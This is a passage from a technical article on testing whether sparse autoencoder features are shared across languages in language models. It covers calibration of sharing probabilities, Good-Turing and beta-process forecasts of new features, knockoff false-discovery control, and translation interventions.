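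| Cosine of at least 0.7 | 0.220 | 0.052 | 0.168 |
| Seed frequency | 0.214 | 0.021 | 0.193 |
| Posterior | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.153 |

The posterior has the best Brier score even though its most confident probabilities are badly wrong, so an analyst who looked only at that score would miss the problem. The remainders also show that a corrected cosine rule, which gives 71 percent for a yes and 17 percent for a no, would beat the uncorrected posterior. A real study would have to estimate the corrections on one set of concepts and score them on another.

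The analyst must also score the concepts that a method fails to find. Korznikov and colleagues' simulation suggests that a method could miss most concepts. Without the missed concepts, the table would cover only the easiest cases, and the analyst would learn little about whether the probabilities are calibrated for the rest.

A thousand statements provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests, because some statements follow from others. If English shares a direction with French and French shares it with Spanish, then English shares it with Spanish. In the worst case, where the ten statements about each concept are either all right or all wrong, the standard error of the 76 percent would be about 7 percentage points instead of 2. That would still put 76 percent about three standard errors below 98 percent. Very high probabilities are harder to confirm. To show with 95 percent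 confidence that a method is wrong no more than once in 1,000 times, the analyst needs about 3,000 independent statements with no errors. No feasible test could confirm a probability such as $1 - 2.5 \times 10^{-18}$, although a few errors would refute it.

A method that passes this test may still be miscalibrated on a language model, because the result depends on the base rate of shared features. In the table, the method gives a probability of at least 0.9 to 68 percent of shared pairs and 15 percent of unshared pairs. If it behaved the same way on a language model that shared only 10 percent of its features between contexts, 34 percent of these confident answers would be correct. If the model shared 80 percent, 95 percent would be correct. The analyst should therefore repeat the test with different base rates, with tokens grouped into documents, and with strengths that differ between contexts,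 because learning when calibration fails is more informative than one good table.

### Predictions about a new context

On real activations, an analyst can hold out a whole language and predict which features will appear in it. For example, the hierarchical beta process gave a probability of about 70 percent that a negation feature common in English would appear at least once in 500 French tokens. With thousands of latents, the analyst can group the forecasts by probability and check whether about 70 percent of the latents given a 70 percent chance of firing do fire. Latents within one language are not independent, so the test needs several held-out languages.

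Passing this test would show that the feature allocation model predicts well when latents fire, but not that it correctly identifies which features the language model shares. For example, a language model might use the same negation feature in English and French while the SAE has a separate latent for each language. A forecast that the English latent will stay silent on French text would then be correct, even though the language model shares the feature.

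The analyst can also forecast how many new features a context will bring. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, provide a comparison that needs no prior. If $K_1$ features have appeared in exactly one of $n$ contexts, their estimate of the expected number of new features in the next context is

$$\hat M = \frac{K_1}{n}.$$

A feature seen in only one context would have been new if that context had come last. Averaging the number of new features over the $n$ possible choices of last context gives $K_1/n$.

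Suppose an analyst has found 10,000 features in five languages, of which 1,500 occur in only one language and 1,000 in exactly two. The estimate is 300 new features in a sixth language. Ayed and colleagues' formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 130 to 500 for the expected number. With so few languages, the estimate tends to be too high, here by up to about 100, and the interval allows for this.

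An IBP with languages as customers and $\beta = 1$, the default in Tetris, would forecast 730 new features once $\alpha$ is set to match the total of 10,000. That is far outside the interval, so the default must be wrong for these data. Setting $\beta$ to also match the number of features found in only one language gives $\beta = 0.16$ and a forecast of 242, which is inside the interval.

The uncertainty around such forecasts also needs checking. Camerlenghi, Favaro and colleagues point out in *Scaled process priors for Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen genetic variation* (2021) that beta process priors with fixed parameters always give a Poisson distribution for the number of new features, so the forecast of 730 in the example would have a standard deviation of only 27. Their alternative, a stable-beta scaled process, gives a wider negative binomial distribution whose mean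 rises with the number of features already seen.

Camerlenghi and colleagues tested their new prior on genetic variants in tumours from 33 types of cancer, using small samples of patients to predict how many new variants the remaining patients would have. With samples of only ten patients, the prior was more accurate than its competitors for all ten of the cancer types with the most patients. Its intervals also had better coverage than those from a beta process prior. Language model features need the same kind of held-out test, although, unlike the variants, they can't be observed directly.

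Good-Turing assumes that contexts are independent draws from one population, so five European languages would be a poor guide to Chinese. The confidence interval also assumes that features appear independently of one another, but a new writing system might introduce hundreds of features at once.

### Knockoffs and false discoveries

An analyst who doesn't need a probability for each feature could instead control the proportion of errors in a list. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for sentiment, using the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews. For each latent he simulated a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other latents but no information about sentiment beyond what the real latents carry. He then trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables and compared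 the weight of each latent, $b_j$, with that of its knockoff, $\tilde b_j$:

$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde b_j|.$$

For an irrelevant latent, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are false discoveries. The method selects all latents with $W_j \ge t$, for the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

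where $q$ is the target rate of false discoveries. With $q = 0.1$, Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 latents. At most 11 latents can have had an equally large negative value, since the ratio would otherwise exceed 0.1.

The guarantee is that, on average over repeated experiments, at most 10 percent of the selected latents are false discoveries. It doesn't require the classifier to be correct, but it does require knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar substituted a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for latents that are often exactly zero. He also concludes that the other 75 percent of latents carry no signal relevant to the task, which is too strong, because a test can miss a real association.

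A false discovery here means a latent that adds no information about sentiment once the other latents are known. The guarantee therefore covers whether a latent is relevant to a task, not whether it is shared. Suppose the task were to detect negation in a mixture of English and French. The method could correctly select a latent that fires in both languages, one that fires only in English and one that fires only in French, because all three would be relevant. Running the method separately in each language would identify latents that are relevant in both, but it would also select a latent halfway between two separate directions.

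A calibrated posterior can also control false discoveries, because the expected share of errors in a list of statements is the average of $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the posterior probability that statement $i$ is true. In the illustrative protocol, this calculation gives an expected error rate of 2 percent for the 360 statements with the highest posterior probabilities, but the actual rate is 24 percent.

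### Interventions across contexts

The most realistic test is to change a feature found in one language and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted in another. Brinkmann and colleagues tried this in Llama 3 8B by removing latents that were important to classifiers for the same grammatical concept in at least two languages. The classifiers' accuracy fell to 61 percent on average. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these latents lowered it to 64 percent, so a small group of widely shared latents accounts for most of the effect. But this shows which latents the classifiers use, and the language model may use different ones.

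In their second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues changed the model's own output. They chose one latent each for tense, number and gender, and set it to an artificial value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change the grammar of the translation, for example from present to past, and it rarely affected the other concepts. But for some concepts, a single latent was often not enough. They also picked the latents by hand, had to tune the values for each concept and language, and sometimes got degenerate text. A calibration test would have to fix these choices in advance, because tuning separately for each language makes success easier and therefore weaker evidence of sharing.

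Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studied what makes a model switch its output to English. Changing a few hand-checked latents per layer did not reproduce the switch, even at layers the study had shown to be causally involved. This held for SAEs with 16,000 and 262,000 latents, when up to 100 latents were changed, and at four times the normal strength. The switch seems to depend on many latents at once, so a failed intervention on one latent doesn't show that two languages lack a shared mechanism.

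Because of such errors, the success rate of interventions should not equal the probability of sharing. Let $s$ be the chance that an intervention carries over when the feature is shared, and $f$ the chance that it does so when the languages have separate features. Among features with a calibrated sharing probability $p$, the expected success rate is

$$ps + (1-p)f.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, features with a probability of 0.8 would succeed 78 percent of the time, and those with a probability of 0.2 would succeed 42 percent. The second group would look badly miscalibrated even though its probabilities are correct. An analyst who knows $s$ and $f$ can correct for this by subtracting $f$ from the success rate and dividing the result by $s - f$.

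Estimating $s$ is fairly easy because the analyst can find a direction in one half of the English data and intervene on the other half, where the feature is shared by construction. Estimating $f$ is much harder because the false positives that matter come from separate features whose directions lie close together. If English and French negation are separate but their directions have a cosine of 0.64, adding the English direction to a French sentence also moves the activation 64 percent as far along the French direction, which may be enough to negate the translation. Nguyen and colleagues' random directions almost never added negation, but random directions are nearly perpendicular to the real one, so they don't test this case. Measuring how often such false positives occur would require pairs of features that are close together but definitely separate, and so far researchers can be sure of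 having such pairs only in synthetic data.
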